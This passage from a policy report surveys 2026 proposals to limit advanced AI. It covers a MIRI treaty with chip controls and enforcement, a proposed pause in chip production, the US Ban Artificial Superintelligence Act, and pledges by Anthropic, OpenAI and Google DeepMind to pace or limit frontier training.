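Members would have access to AI chips, but by default nobody could sell them to countries outside the treaty. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against its facilities. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack even without a treaty, and that the treaty would give them alternatives and rules. But a mistaken report about a data centre could start a war, and few governments would risk attacking a country with nuclear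 weapons.

A member could also leave after giving twelve months' notice. Because the treaty lets chips stay in use, a country that broke the rules might be able to train a dangerous system quickly. Scher and colleagues think that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the time this takes to a decade or more, but they accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing AI.

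Barnett and colleagues describe a less intrusive alternative, a worldwide pause in the production of new AI chips. Rival governments could verify it by watching a few dozen large factories. They think a pause that began early enough might delay dangerous AI for decades, even without a research ban. The pause would spare researchers most of the surveillance, but methods would keep improving and make existing chips more useful every year.

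### The political position at the end of 2026

A bill in Congress would go part of the way toward such a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

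HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban would extend to systems with dangerous features such as recursive self-improvement. The bill also calls for agreements to stop other countries from developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The main provisions in these accounts concern AI systems. An American ban on publishing methods, like the one in Article VIII, would also have to survive First Amendment limits on prior restraint.

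Democrats won control of both houses in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, another sponsor, urged them to make a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban their first priorities. Both versions of the bill were still in committee, and supporters will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump could veto any bill that passes, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

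The leading companies are asking for limits too. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would slow the use of AI to build better AI but would not stop another group from finding or publishing a method.

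OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, based first on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Google DeepMind called for strict limits the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). The companies have both safety and commercial reasons to want common rules. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of its own pause in September, and a rule that bound everyone would remove that disadvantage.

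None of this is support for the MIRI treaty, which would stop the companies from training better general-purpose models for years. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to vote for the treaty, and China would also have to agree to it. MIRI points out that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
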